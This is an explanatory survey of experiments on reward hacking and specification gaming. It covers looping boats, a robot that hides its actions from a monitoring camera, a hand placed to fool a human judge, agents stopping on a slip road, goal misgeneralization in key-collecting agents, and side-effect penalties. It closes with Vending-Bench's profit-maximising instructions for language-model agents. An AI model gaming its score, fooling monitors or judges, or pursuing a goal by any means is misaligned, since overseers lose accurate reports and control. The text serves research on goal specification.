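Unlike an ideal planner, a trained agent doesn't check every plan. It tries actions and gradually repeats those that earn reward, so it may never find a flaw in its counter. Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle whether it will, but experiments can show what happens in particular cases. The best-known experiments date from 2015 to 2022 and used small neural networks. As evidence of what AI systems can do, they are now mainly of historical interest, but they still show how the failures happen.

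### A boat that went in circles

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an experiment with it that Amodei and Clark published on OpenAI's blog in 2016. The aim was for the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent also received a reward for hitting green power-up blocks along the track, which was meant to help it learn. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly instead of completing the course.

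This is the same trick as dropping and picking up a diamond, but here an agent found it by trial and error. A potential-based bonus would have cancelled out over each circle. Rewarding each block only once per race would also have removed the incentive to keep circling.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) mention in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that other researchers saw loops like the boat's in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist. In each game, the agent kept repeating a poor route because the route earned a small reward every time.

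### Blocking the camera

In September 2015, Stuart Armstrong, who studies how to control advanced AI, proposed a small world in which an agent could learn to deceive the device that supervises it. The board has 5 rows and 7 columns, with six blocks, a robot that can push but not pull them, and a hole in the bottom right corner. The designer wants exactly one block in the hole. Each block that goes in earns the robot 1 point with probability 0.99. A camera monitors the bottom row and ends the run when it detects a block going in, but another block in that row obstructs its view.

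The robot starts in the top right corner, directly above a block. If it moves down three times, it pushes that block into the hole, the camera ends the run, and the expected score is 0.99. The robot can score higher by first pushing a different block into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera's view. It can then push the other five blocks into the hole unseen, followed by the one blocking the camera, for an expected score of 6 × 0.99 = 5.94.

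An agent with no concept of a camera could find this trick by chance, even if it only keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each position. That might take a long time, because there are nearly 59 million ways to arrange the robot and the remaining blocks.

Two programmers later built a working version. Their agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each action. They lowered the probability of a reward to 0.8 because learning was very slow at 0.99. All of the agent's moves were random at first, and the random share halved with every tenfold increase in total moves. Within 3,000 moves, the agent learned to push a block into the hole. By 30,000 moves, it seemed to have learned to push a block into the bottom row first.

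The programmers found it hard to tell what the network had learned, and they gave no scores that would show whether the agent was collecting extra blocks. Their results also call for caution because, in their version, the board resets after the camera ends a run. If the agent values the rewards it earns after a reset, it does best by repeating the honest plan, which delivers a block every three moves. A plan that blocks the camera takes more than twice as long to deliver even one. The agent therefore has a reason to cheat only if the score covers a single run.

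### Counting the failures

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna and colleagues collect around 60 cases in which an agent met the literal terms of its goal without doing what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulated physics.

A collection like this proves that such failures happen and helps designers recognise common mistakes. It can't show how often they happen, because people submit surprising failures but not the runs in which a counter worked as intended. Sixty failures would be far more worrying among 100 experiments than among 100,000.

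Whether a case counts as a failure also depends on the purpose of the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use a game to compare learning algorithms, finding a loophole shows that an agent's algorithm works well. The same behaviour is a problem when someone wants the boat to finish the race. They also argue that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so designers will need to specify goals more carefully as agents improve.

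### Nine flawed scores

Pan and colleagues tested this argument in four simulations, for which they wrote nine flawed scores. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on each flawed score and measured the results with a separate "true" reward. The largest network was between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | True reward | Flawed score | True reward as networks grew |
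|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes with little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Did not fall |
| Road traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Fell suddenly |
| Road traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Fell suddenly |
| Road traffic | Same | Measures speed only near a merge | Fell suddenly |
| COVID-19 policy | Low health, economic and political costs | Gives health too little weight | Did not fall |
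| COVID-19 policy | Same | Leaves out political costs | Fell suddenly |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points and smooth flying | Gives smooth flying too little weight | Did not fall |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | Did not fall |
| Blood sugar control | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk instead of cost | Fell gradually |

In one of the traffic experiments, the agent controlled cars joining a busy highway, and its score was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and never merge.

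A hypothetical example shows how stopping one car can raise the score, which is based on average speed, while making the average commute longer. Suppose there are 20 cars on a 3-kilometre stretch. If the last one merges, they all travel at 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 can travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds, which raises the average speed of all 20 to 28.5 metres per second. But if the stopped car's journey takes ten minutes in total, the average journey time rises to 125 seconds.

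Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. It makes testing difficult, because a designer who tried a series of small networks would see cars merge successfully and might expect the same from a slightly larger one. In the traffic case, a "larger" network could still be small, since the one that Pan and colleagues used as their example of acceptable behaviour had a single hidden layer of four units.

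Training length and the precision of the agent's controls mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, giving smooth flying too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training both scores rose at first and then the true score fell. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent more precise control of its acceleration lowered the true score and left the flawed one about the same.

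Checking whether a score rises and falls with the true reward does not reliably reveal a flaw in the score. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs, both early in training and for the trained agent. In most cases it was clearly positive, even where the agent went on to exploit the flaw. But the pairs of score and true reward with the highest correlations showed no hacking, and the case with a negative correlation, which used average speed in place of commute time, was among the worst.

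The experiments support the argument that more capable agents can do more damage with the same flawed goal. They don't establish five in nine as a general rate, because Pan and colleagues chose the flaws to study them. Whether an agent counts as failing also depends on which reward they called the true one. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political cost of imposing restrictions before people can see a reason for them.

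The blood sugar result is similar. The larger networks lowered the patient's risk of a dangerous episode but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who can easily afford insulin might prefer the treatment that Pan and colleagues count as worse.

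In Riverraid, by contrast, a score that looks quite different from the true reward worked well. Agents that learned to survive without shooting passed more checkpoints and so earned more points in the game. Some agents, however, survived by using a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the clock runs.

### Spotting a bad policy without the true reward

Outside an experiment, the designer may have no true reward to check a policy against. Pan and colleagues therefore tested programs that try to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network whose behaviour people have found acceptable. At regular points in a run, the detector calculates how likely each policy is to choose each action in the same situation. The more these probabilities differ between the two policies, the more suspicious the unknown policy is.

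One of the researchers had labelled the 13 policies for the COVID-19 simulation, six as problematic and seven as acceptable, which gives 42 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. The best detector, which measured how much the difference between policies varied over a run, rated the problematic policy as more suspicious in 37 of these pairs. Another, which used the average difference, did so in only 19, slightly worse than guessing.

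The ranking reversed for the traffic score that measures speed only near a merge. The detector that had done best on COVID-19 got 57% of pairs right, and the one that had done worst got 75%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so a designer would need to know which one to use before knowing what was wrong. If the designer then trained the agent to avoid setting off the detector, the agent might also learn to fool it.

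### Too many keys

Agents can also collect things pointlessly when the counter is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) followed a suggestion by Matthew Barnett and trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened but none for picking up keys.

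The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A comment on jbkjr and Langosco's *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an earlier account of the same experiment, suggests that the goal could instead be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Both descriptions fit the agent's detours for keys, but an agent with the second goal would eventually open every chest, so the detours would only delay it. At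 the training discount factor of 0.999 per step, a 100-step detour would reduce the value of the last chest by about 10%.

The keys agent and the CoastRunners boat both keep gathering things that don't help, but for different reasons. The boat was earning a high score from a badly written counter. The designer of the keys experiment counted the right thing, opened chests, but the agent scored poorly in the new mazes because it had learned a different goal that happened to produce good scores in training. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization.

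The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Rewriting the counter would stop the boat from circling, but the counter in the keys experiment is already correct. Because it is correct, the designer can see from the drop in score that something is wrong, but could not detect the boat's problem this way.

More varied training reduced goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues also used CoinRun, a game in which the agent must reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run to the right, and in tests it often ran past coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough.

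The website for *Goal Misgeneralization* shows a result similar to the keys result. An agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained in 25-step runs kept collecting many shields in 200-step runs, even after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained in 100-step runs switched almost entirely to apples, presumably because they had more experience of a world without monsters.

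More recent work tries to get this benefit when situations that reveal an agent's goal are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) again uses keys and chests, with two main kinds of level. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours that the other agent would not.

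Suppose only one training level in 1,000 has surplus keys, and an agent that pursues keys for their own sake scores 10% below the best possible score there. Its average score falls by only 0.01%, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Minimax regret training tries to minimise the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. A single level that exposes the flaw can therefore have a large effect on training.

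This approach works only if the training program can produce such levels. It also doesn't help if the counter is wrong, because it calculates regret from the score the designer wrote. A boat that circles for points as efficiently as possible therefore has zero regret.

### Why milestones resist farming

One of the clearest successes of training agents on counts is DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) gave it 1 point for each of 12 kinds of item on the way to a diamond, from the first log to the iron pickaxe and the diamond itself. Each kind of item earned a point only once per episode, and an episode lasted up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes.

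The once-only rule removes the reason to keep collecting an easy item just for points. Suppose an agent can collect a log every 100 steps. If every log earned a point, it could score 360 in one episode by chopping trees, compared with 12 for completing the whole chain. Under the once-only rule, the second log earns nothing, but the agent still has a reason to collect it because it needs more wood for the tools that earn the next points.

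This kind of score depends on the past, since a log is worth 1 point only if the agent hasn't had one before. Hafner and colleagues therefore gave the agent a record of the largest number of each item it had held during the episode. They also subtracted 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and added 0.01 for each heart it regained. The penalty and reward cancel, so the agent can't gain points by repeatedly hurting itself and recovering.

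The rule works only if the program applies it correctly, and MineRL's once-only task did not always do so. In the forum thread *It seems the server is using ObtainDiamondDense env for evaluation*, an entrant reported that rewards seemed to be doubled as well as repeated. Someone replied that repeated rewards should not be possible and that anyone who saw them should report a bug.

Hafner and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. The original program ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before the diamond had reached its inventory, so many successful runs received no reward for the diamond. The researchers removed this rule.

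Other designs reward more than one copy of an item, up to a limit. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021), an agent on the same task could earn a reward for each item it needed until it had the required amount. This gives the agent more guidance than a single reward, since it learns that the second and third pieces of stone are useful too. If the agent found a way to be rewarded twice for the same piece, the limit would keep the gain small.

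### What DreamerV3 achieved

DreamerV3 has three neural networks. One learns to predict what will happen after each action, another estimates how much reward will follow, and a third chooses the actions. The system improves mainly by practising on sequences it predicts, so it needs less experience in the game itself.

The milestones mattered because the system discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. A reward 2,000 steps (100 seconds of play) away is worth about 0.25% of an immediate one. An experienced human player needs around 20 minutes to find a diamond, so a single reward at the end would have had almost no influence on what the agent did at the start. An agent that moved at random would also hardly ever have reached that reward.

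Hafner and colleagues trained the system ten times from scratch, without recordings of human players. All ten agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Each run took about nine days on a single graphics processor. Three other learning algorithms, which the researchers had adjusted for the task, got no further than the iron pickaxe.

However, the agents found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training, according to the preprint of this work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). Their average score was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of the other algorithms. Diamonds contributed only 0.004 points to that average, so almost all of the difference came from reaching earlier items more often.

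The same behaviour would score differently under different weights. In the 2019 MineRL competition, each stage was worth twice as much as the one before, except the diamond, which was worth four times as much, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). If a diamond earned 1,024 points, as in MineRL's later documentation, a success rate of 0.4% would add about 4 points to the average. Hafner and colleagues chose equal weights to make the total easy to interpret.

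They also made the game easier by making blocks break within a few steps. Breaking a block in Minecraft normally means holding down a button for hundreds of steps. They estimated that an agent picking at random from 25 actions would have about a 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ chance of breaking a block of wood this way.

The result shows that a counter can guide an agent through a long and difficult task when it has a low maximum and each point requires real progress. The experiment doesn't test whether the agent would respect anything else. The score doesn't account for damage to the landscape, and the agent has no reason to consider other players' property.

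A later version, Dreamer 4, learns without playing the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learns from a fixed set of recordings, 2,500 hours of human play with the players' actions and notes of events in the game. The stated reason for using only recordings is that letting a partly trained agent act is often unsafe or impractical, for example with a robot. It also means the agent can't find a loophole in the real game during training, though it could still learn to exploit mistakes in its own predictions of how the game works. When it plays after training, it uses an ordinary mouse and keyboard and has to craft items through the on-screen menus.

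## Experiments with goals stated as changes to the world

Agents can game a goal about the state of the world just as they can game a counter. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Popov and others wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The arm earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face whenever it wasn't touching the block. It learned to flip the red block over. If the two blocks are equally tall, this raises the bottom face as high as stacking would, and is much easier than picking the block up.

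A fuller description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. The conditions also cover only two blocks, so an arm could meet them all and still sweep everything else off the table.

### Protecting what the goal leaves out

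*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a game that tests whether agents leave alone things that aren't part of their goal. The agent walks around a board that follows the rules of the Game of Life, and it can add or remove a live cell next to it. It earns 3 points for each live cell it adds on a blue square and 1 point for each red cell it removes, and it loses the same points if the change is undone. The reward is therefore the change in the value of the board. The board also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward and often fall apart if the agent disturbs them.

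To measure side effects, the program compares the final board with what would have happened without the agent. Some boards contain spawners, which create new live cells at random, so a single comparison would be misleading. The program runs both versions for another 1,000 steps and works out how often each square holds a green cell. It then calculates the earth mover's distance between the two sets of averages, which is the smallest total change that turns one into the other. Moving a cell by d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the total, which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.96 for ten, while creating or removing a cell adds 1. A pattern that has shifted slightly therefore adds much less to the score than one that has vanished.

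Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. A penalty used in training must treat all colours alike, because an agent that learned to avoid green cells in particular would have learned only what the designers told it to protect.

The agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Without a penalty, their side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on the task. After that, they became more efficient but no safer. On some boards, they could reach the exit through either a fragile green pattern or a yellow one that would soon grow back. The green route was easier, so an agent that maximised its reward would take it.

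A penalty for every cell that differed from the starting board helped when nothing else on the board was changing, though the agents still did a lot of damage. If the penalty was too large, they did nothing. With spawners on the board, the agents lost points for changes they hadn't caused, and an agent would destroy the spawners to stop them from creating new patterns. This is the interference predicted in the formal work on starting-state baselines.

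### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a penalty that depends on what the agent could still do afterwards. They call the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies one or more auxiliary goals, which needn't have anything to do with the task, and the reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

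R is the ordinary reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal. The penalty therefore uses the stepwise inaction baseline.

Suppose the agent could collect 10 points for an auxiliary goal if it waited, but only 6 if it destroyed a pattern. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for destroying the pattern is 0.4 points. If the agent pushes a crate that it can push back in one step, it loses at most one step's discount. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Turner and colleagues used, that is 0.3 of the 10 points, so the penalty is at most 0.03. The penalty is small for changes that are easy to reverse. But it depends on the size of the difference, whether a loss or a gain, so an action that greatly increased the points the agent could collect for the auxiliary goal would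 also incur a penalty.

Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, which they did not choose for its meaning. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the board into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward each action would let it collect, then 3.9 million steps on the real task with the penalty. The table compares the results with those of PPO agents that had no penalty.

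| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Add cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Add cells, with spawners | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The simple penalty for changing the starting board protected green cells better than AUP did in two of the tasks without spawners, but its agents earned less reward. In tasks with spawners, they usually earned no reward. AUP was the better compromise on boards that change by themselves, and most interesting simulated worlds change in this way.

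It isn't clear why one arbitrary goal works. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces what an agent can achieve for a wide range of goals, so almost any goal can be used to detect the loss. But four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, which surprised them. The benefit also varied. In further runs on the easiest task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the main experiment. The agents were tested on the same small sets of boards they trained on, and side effects tended to increase when the training set was larger. The penalty also doesn't prevent damage while the agent is still learning, and a λ well above 0.5 made the agent stop moving.

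Later work keeps the basic idea but applies it differently. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, a 2020 follow-up on SafeLife, uses the side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that can work across tasks. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but aims to penalise only changes for the worse. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks the limit. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents when testing finished agents, not while training them.

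### Tasks that people judge

A penalty for side effects can protect a village, but it can't tell an agent what a suitable house looks like. The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 left that to human judges. For each of the four Minecraft tasks, entrants received recordings of people doing it as well as written instructions. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the instructions:

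- find a cave within 3 minutes, without digging down from the surface
- make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, within 5 minutes
- build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, within 5 minutes
- build a house in the style of the village and give a short tour of it, within 12 minutes

The organisers still had to rule out some shortcuts, so they explained that harming the village includes taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. Johannes makes similar additions in Mayer's scenes, but here a judge could also mark an agent down for something nobody had thought to forbid.

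The judges compared agents in pairs and could call a draw. The organisers rescaled the resulting scores for each task so that the average was 0. In 2022 they also included two expert human players and an agent that acted at random.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
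| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation agent | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

No entrant came close to the human players on any task. GoUp did well at building houses largely because its programmers had written fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors. It used neural networks to find animals, caves and flat ground. The 2021 winner, KAIROS, also combined learned and hand-written parts. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that a team can place high on a leaderboard without doing what the competition was meant to encourage, so they gave separate prizes for research ideas.

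Agents that copied people could also leave out the main step of a task. In their proposal for the competition, Shah and colleagues report that an imitation agent learned to go near waterfalls but didn't usually make one. Pouring the water is one action out of thousands, so leaving it out hardly affects how closely an agent matches the recordings of people.

Another approach is to train an agent on a reward function learned from people's judgements. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team NotYourRL tried this. For lack of time, the team labelled pairs of clips automatically, preferring human play to the agent's, the agent's to random play, and later clips to earlier ones. The learned reward function picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it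 produced no visible improvement, so the team left it out of its entry. Apparently, a reward function can learn to distinguish human play from an agent's without learning what counts as doing a task well, such as making a good waterfall.

### Learning the goal from videos

These competitions are now out of date as a guide to what agents can do. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returned to the same tasks with a system called Mirror, which learns without rewards or records of which keys people pressed. A large video model takes what the agent has seen so far and generates the next moments of a video in which the task goes well. A second network predicts which key presses and mouse movements would produce those moments, and the agent tries them.

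The second network starts untrained, so the early attempts fail. But it learns which images followed which actions in each attempt, whether or not the plan worked. The system also adds random variation to the actions. If the agent hasn't yet learned to break a block, the video model keeps generating plans in which the block breaks until a random action succeeds, and the network can then learn from that action.

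Ryu and colleagues trained the video model on 2,946 hours of Minecraft play and then on recordings of each BASALT task. After 5 hours of practice in the game, Mirror had the highest success rate of the methods they compared on the cave and waterfall tasks. They believe Mirror is the first system to make waterfalls without hand-written rules or separate image classifiers.

A version trained on recordings that included the players' actions also obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4, which does use a reward. So an agent given its goal through videos can outperform one rewarded by a counter, even at a task that is easy to count, although much of the system's knowledge comes from Mirror's 14-billion-parameter video model. Nobody has to define a beautiful waterfall for this agent, but a success rate doesn't show how its waterfalls would compare with a person's if someone judged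 them side by side.

### Slow judges and judges who can be fooled

Human judges give feedback far more slowly than a counter does. *BEDD* reports that 65 people spent a total of 273 hours making 3,049 comparisons for the 2022 competition, or about 11 an hour. A counter in Minecraft can be read 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, they allowed at most 10 hours of human feedback across all four tasks.

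Milani and colleagues discarded 417 of the judges' answers as poor, for example because their explanations were copied or irrelevant. Between 28 and 44% of the remaining comparisons were draws, depending on the task, down from 80% in 2021. Part of that improvement may have come from using different judges.

In *BEDD*, judges also compared the agents on specific points, such as the choice of location and the quality of the picture, which helps to show what their verdicts mean. GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as the human players but did much worse on everything else about the task, which a simple check for a waterfall would have missed. The dataset also includes counts of mouse clicks and movement keys as rough signs of progress. *BEDD* warns against training an agent to maximise these counts, because it could easily exploit them.

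People who judge from images can make the same mistake as a program that checks a camera feed. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It moved its hand between the camera and the object, so the person watching thought it had succeeded. The goal condition was right, but the person could check it from only one view.

An AI judge is quicker but has similar weaknesses. In *VoyagerVision* (2025), a language-model agent attempted five kinds of Minecraft structure ten times each, and another part of the system judged whether each attempt had worked. It reported 20 successes, but a manual check found 18. Both errors concerned the same kind of structure, for which it reported four successes instead of two, so an error rate that looks small overall can be large for a particular goal.

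A program that reads the world state can't make this kind of visual mistake, but someone has to turn the goal into a test. *MineExplorer* (2026), a set of Minecraft tests for AI agents, checks building tasks by counting the right blocks in a box around the site and requiring a minimum number. This turns the goal back into a count, limited to one area. If the test checks nothing else, it will pass a large enough heap of the right blocks inside the box and fail a good building just outside it.

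### An assistant that doesn't know the plan

In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a person and an AI assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, and the assistant is not given a fixed goal. Only the person can see the plan, so the assistant has to work it out from what the person builds. This is an assistance game, in which two players share a reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The assistant has no reason to keep a wrong guess about the plan.

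The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each can hold one of ten kinds of block, including air. The distance from the plan is the fewest blocks the players would have to place or break to complete it. Each correct change earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1 point, whoever makes it. Over a whole run, the points add up to the reduction in distance. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, far too many for the assistant to consider one by one.

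The assistant trained with PPO learned almost nothing useful here. An assistant that doesn't know the plan usually places the wrong block at first, so early in training it learns to place none. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own changes, and not for the person's, and adding extra encouragement to place blocks correctly, but it still built only 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own changes could be dangerous, because it might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place those blocks itself.

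The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network takes the history so far as input and outputs promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each kind of block at every position in the plan, and a prediction of the person's next action. A search then tries out sequences of actions, using the network's predictions for the person's moves and averaging the reward over the possible plans. The network is then trained on the results of the search, the person's actual moves and the true plan.

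Suppose the network assigns a 70% probability to a plank belonging in an empty position. Placing it has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so an assistant that looked only one step ahead would wait for more evidence. The person's corrections provide some of that evidence. If the assistant builds the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant breaks the others.

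Training requires a simulated person because real people can't play enough games. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half with a human helper. Simulated builders that pursued the highest reward worked much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Builders that only copied people made mistakes that accumulated, so they finished less of the house. Builders that combined copying with planning matched people's speed, and training with them produced the best assistants.

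Laidlaw and colleagues used this simulated builder to compare AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways similar to ordinary AI assistants. One learned to predict a builder's next action and acted when its confidence was high. Another received further training on the actions of an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
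| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order varied, and they didn't know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

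The trial is good evidence that an agent can pursue a detailed condition of the world that nobody has described to it. However, the condition was unusually clear because each participant had an exact blueprint on the screen, while someone building their own house may not know what they want until they see it. The scoring is also strict about position, so a perfect house one block to the left of the plan could lose many points, although the shift would be a small change by SafeLife's measure. During training, the assistant had little to gain by fooling the simulated person, but only because the program could calculate the true reward from a collection of finished houses.

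### Asking people to write the goal

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people who state an objective directly find it easier to describe the desired condition than to assign points. Fifteen participants, mostly unfamiliar with AI, watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger and charge its battery. For each video, they wrote an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward. To write a goal, they chose which of six or seven facts should be true at the end. To write a reward, they filled in a table with points for taking each action while each fact was true.

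The participants strongly preferred goals. About 87% found goals easier to specify, and specifying them took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for rewards. But participants specified rewards correctly more often. Rani and colleagues then ran two follow-ups. In one, the videos showed when facts stopped being true. In the other, participants saw only the suitcase task and gave points for facts without considering actions. A separate group of 15 saw a finished goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it.

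| Test | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing objectives, main test | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Writing objectives, clearer videos | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Writing objectives, points for facts only | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Predicting behaviour | 42 of 45 | 41 of 45 |

The most common mistake with goals was to include something that happened along the way. For example, participants chose "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. They were describing a series of events, but a goal could describe only the final state. A table of rewards can give points for intermediate steps, so thinking this way did less harm there.

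Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts can use both forms about equally well, and they call the findings preliminary. Only five participants saw the clearer videos, which removed most of the difference. The tasks were small and involved no chance. None of the rewards was for maximising a quantity, so the study doesn't show that people can write rewards of that kind safely. A reward counted as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in the video, even if it would have led the robot to do something quite different in another room.

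## Language-model agents told to maximise a balance

Most of the agents trained to maximise a count started with no knowledge of their world and found loopholes by trial and error. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on text about refunds, haggling and competition law. A designer can give it a goal in ordinary words, and it can often identify which ways of reaching that goal people would object to. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, has become the best-known test of what such a model does when its only stated goal is to maximise a balance.

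### A year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to find out whether a model could run a business for a long time without losing track of what it was doing. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, sets prices, pays a daily fee and deals with customers. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the second version added suppliers who act in bad faith, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who want refunds. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

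The score is the money in the agent's account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Satisfied customers and unsold stock add nothing to it, so a crate of drinks that the agent buys on the last day and doesn't sell lowers the score by its full price. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

The agent's instructions match how it is scored. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, quotes some of them in its system card (a report on how a model performed in tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. They tell the agent that its bank balance is the only thing that counts and that it should "do what it takes to maximize profits".

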